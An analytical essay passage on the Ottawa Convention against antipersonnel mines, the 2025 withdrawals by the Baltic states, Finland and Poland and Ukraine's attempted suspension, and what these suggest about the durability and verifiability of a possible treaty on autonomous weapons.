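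The Ottawa Convention forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and they have destroyed more than 50 million. The treaty also seems to have influenced countries that never joined. The United States, which had stopped exporting these mines in 1992, barely used them in the following decades, and many other non-members stopped exporting them. This is the strongest evidence against the view of diplomats who think a ban without the big producers achieves nothing.

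The mine ban's influence has weakened. In 2022 the Biden administration limited American use of antipersonnel mines to the defence of South Korea, but in 2024 it sent some to Ukraine. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth reportedly ordered the 2022 policy reversed, including its geographical limit.

### The countries that left

Between April and June 2025 five parliaments voted to leave the mine ban.

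| Country | Joined | Vote to leave | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawing from the mine ban in March 2025. They argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their armies needed more freedom in choosing how to defend the border. Finland gave similar reasons for withdrawing. Russia has never accepted the ban and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

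Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. Under the convention, a withdrawal normally takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the convention, and several other members objected. The convention has no provision for suspension and forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances".

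### What the mine ban can predict

Five of the mine ban treaty's 166 members, about 3%, have left, and the first withdrawal took effect more than 26 years after the treaty entered into force. The ban looks durable by these measures, though most members gave up little by joining because they do not expect an invasion. All five that left are among the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia. Norway, the sixth, decided to stay, so fear of Russia did not make withdrawal inevitable, but it was evidently a strong reason to withdraw.

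A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would face pressure from members to leave almost at once. With the mine ban, that pressure came a generation later, because Europe's governments mostly expected peace when it took effect. Jamming in Ukraine already gives both armies a reason to let drones finish attacks without an operator, and a country that fears being attacked next would hesitate to give up that option.

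The withdrawals also cast doubt on the idea that armies would lose little from a ban limited to weapons aimed at people. The Ottawa Convention allows anti-vehicle mines, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states decided that they needed mines against infantry too. Their generals might one day make the same argument for automatic sentry guns. However, the mine ban allows weapons that a soldier fires on command, and the ICRC's proposal would too, so armies would still have an alternative.

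In other respects, mines are a poor guide to the debate over autonomous weapons. Much of the stigma against mines arose because farmers and children lost legs to them years after a war had ended. A loitering munition usually destroys itself within hours, and few deaths have so far been traced with confidence to target selection by a machine. Campaigners against autonomous weapons therefore have to rely more on principle and on forecasts of harm. Their opponents can also claim that better versions will save civilians, which would have been hard to defend for mines.

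By 1997 the antipersonnel mine was an old weapon, and many generals thought they could manage without it. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are still improving, and the large powers expect more from them each year. A two-tier treaty would require less of armies than the mine ban did, because they could keep most autonomous weapons under rules instead of giving up a whole class. This might make the treaty easier to join, but compliance with its limits on area and duration would be harder to check than the absence of mines.

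It would also be easier to reverse. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the ban and has to buy or make new ones now that it has left, which gives its neighbours some warning. A state that had disabled target selection on its drones could restore it with a software update, perhaps before its withdrawal took effect, and inspectors would struggle to detect the update.

Negotiators could ask for a longer notice period for withdrawal. The CCW already requires a year, twice as long as the Ottawa Convention, and both treaties keep a state at war bound until the fighting ends. But Ukraine's declaration suggests that a government under invasion may look for another way to escape its obligations if a treaty doesn't let it withdraw.
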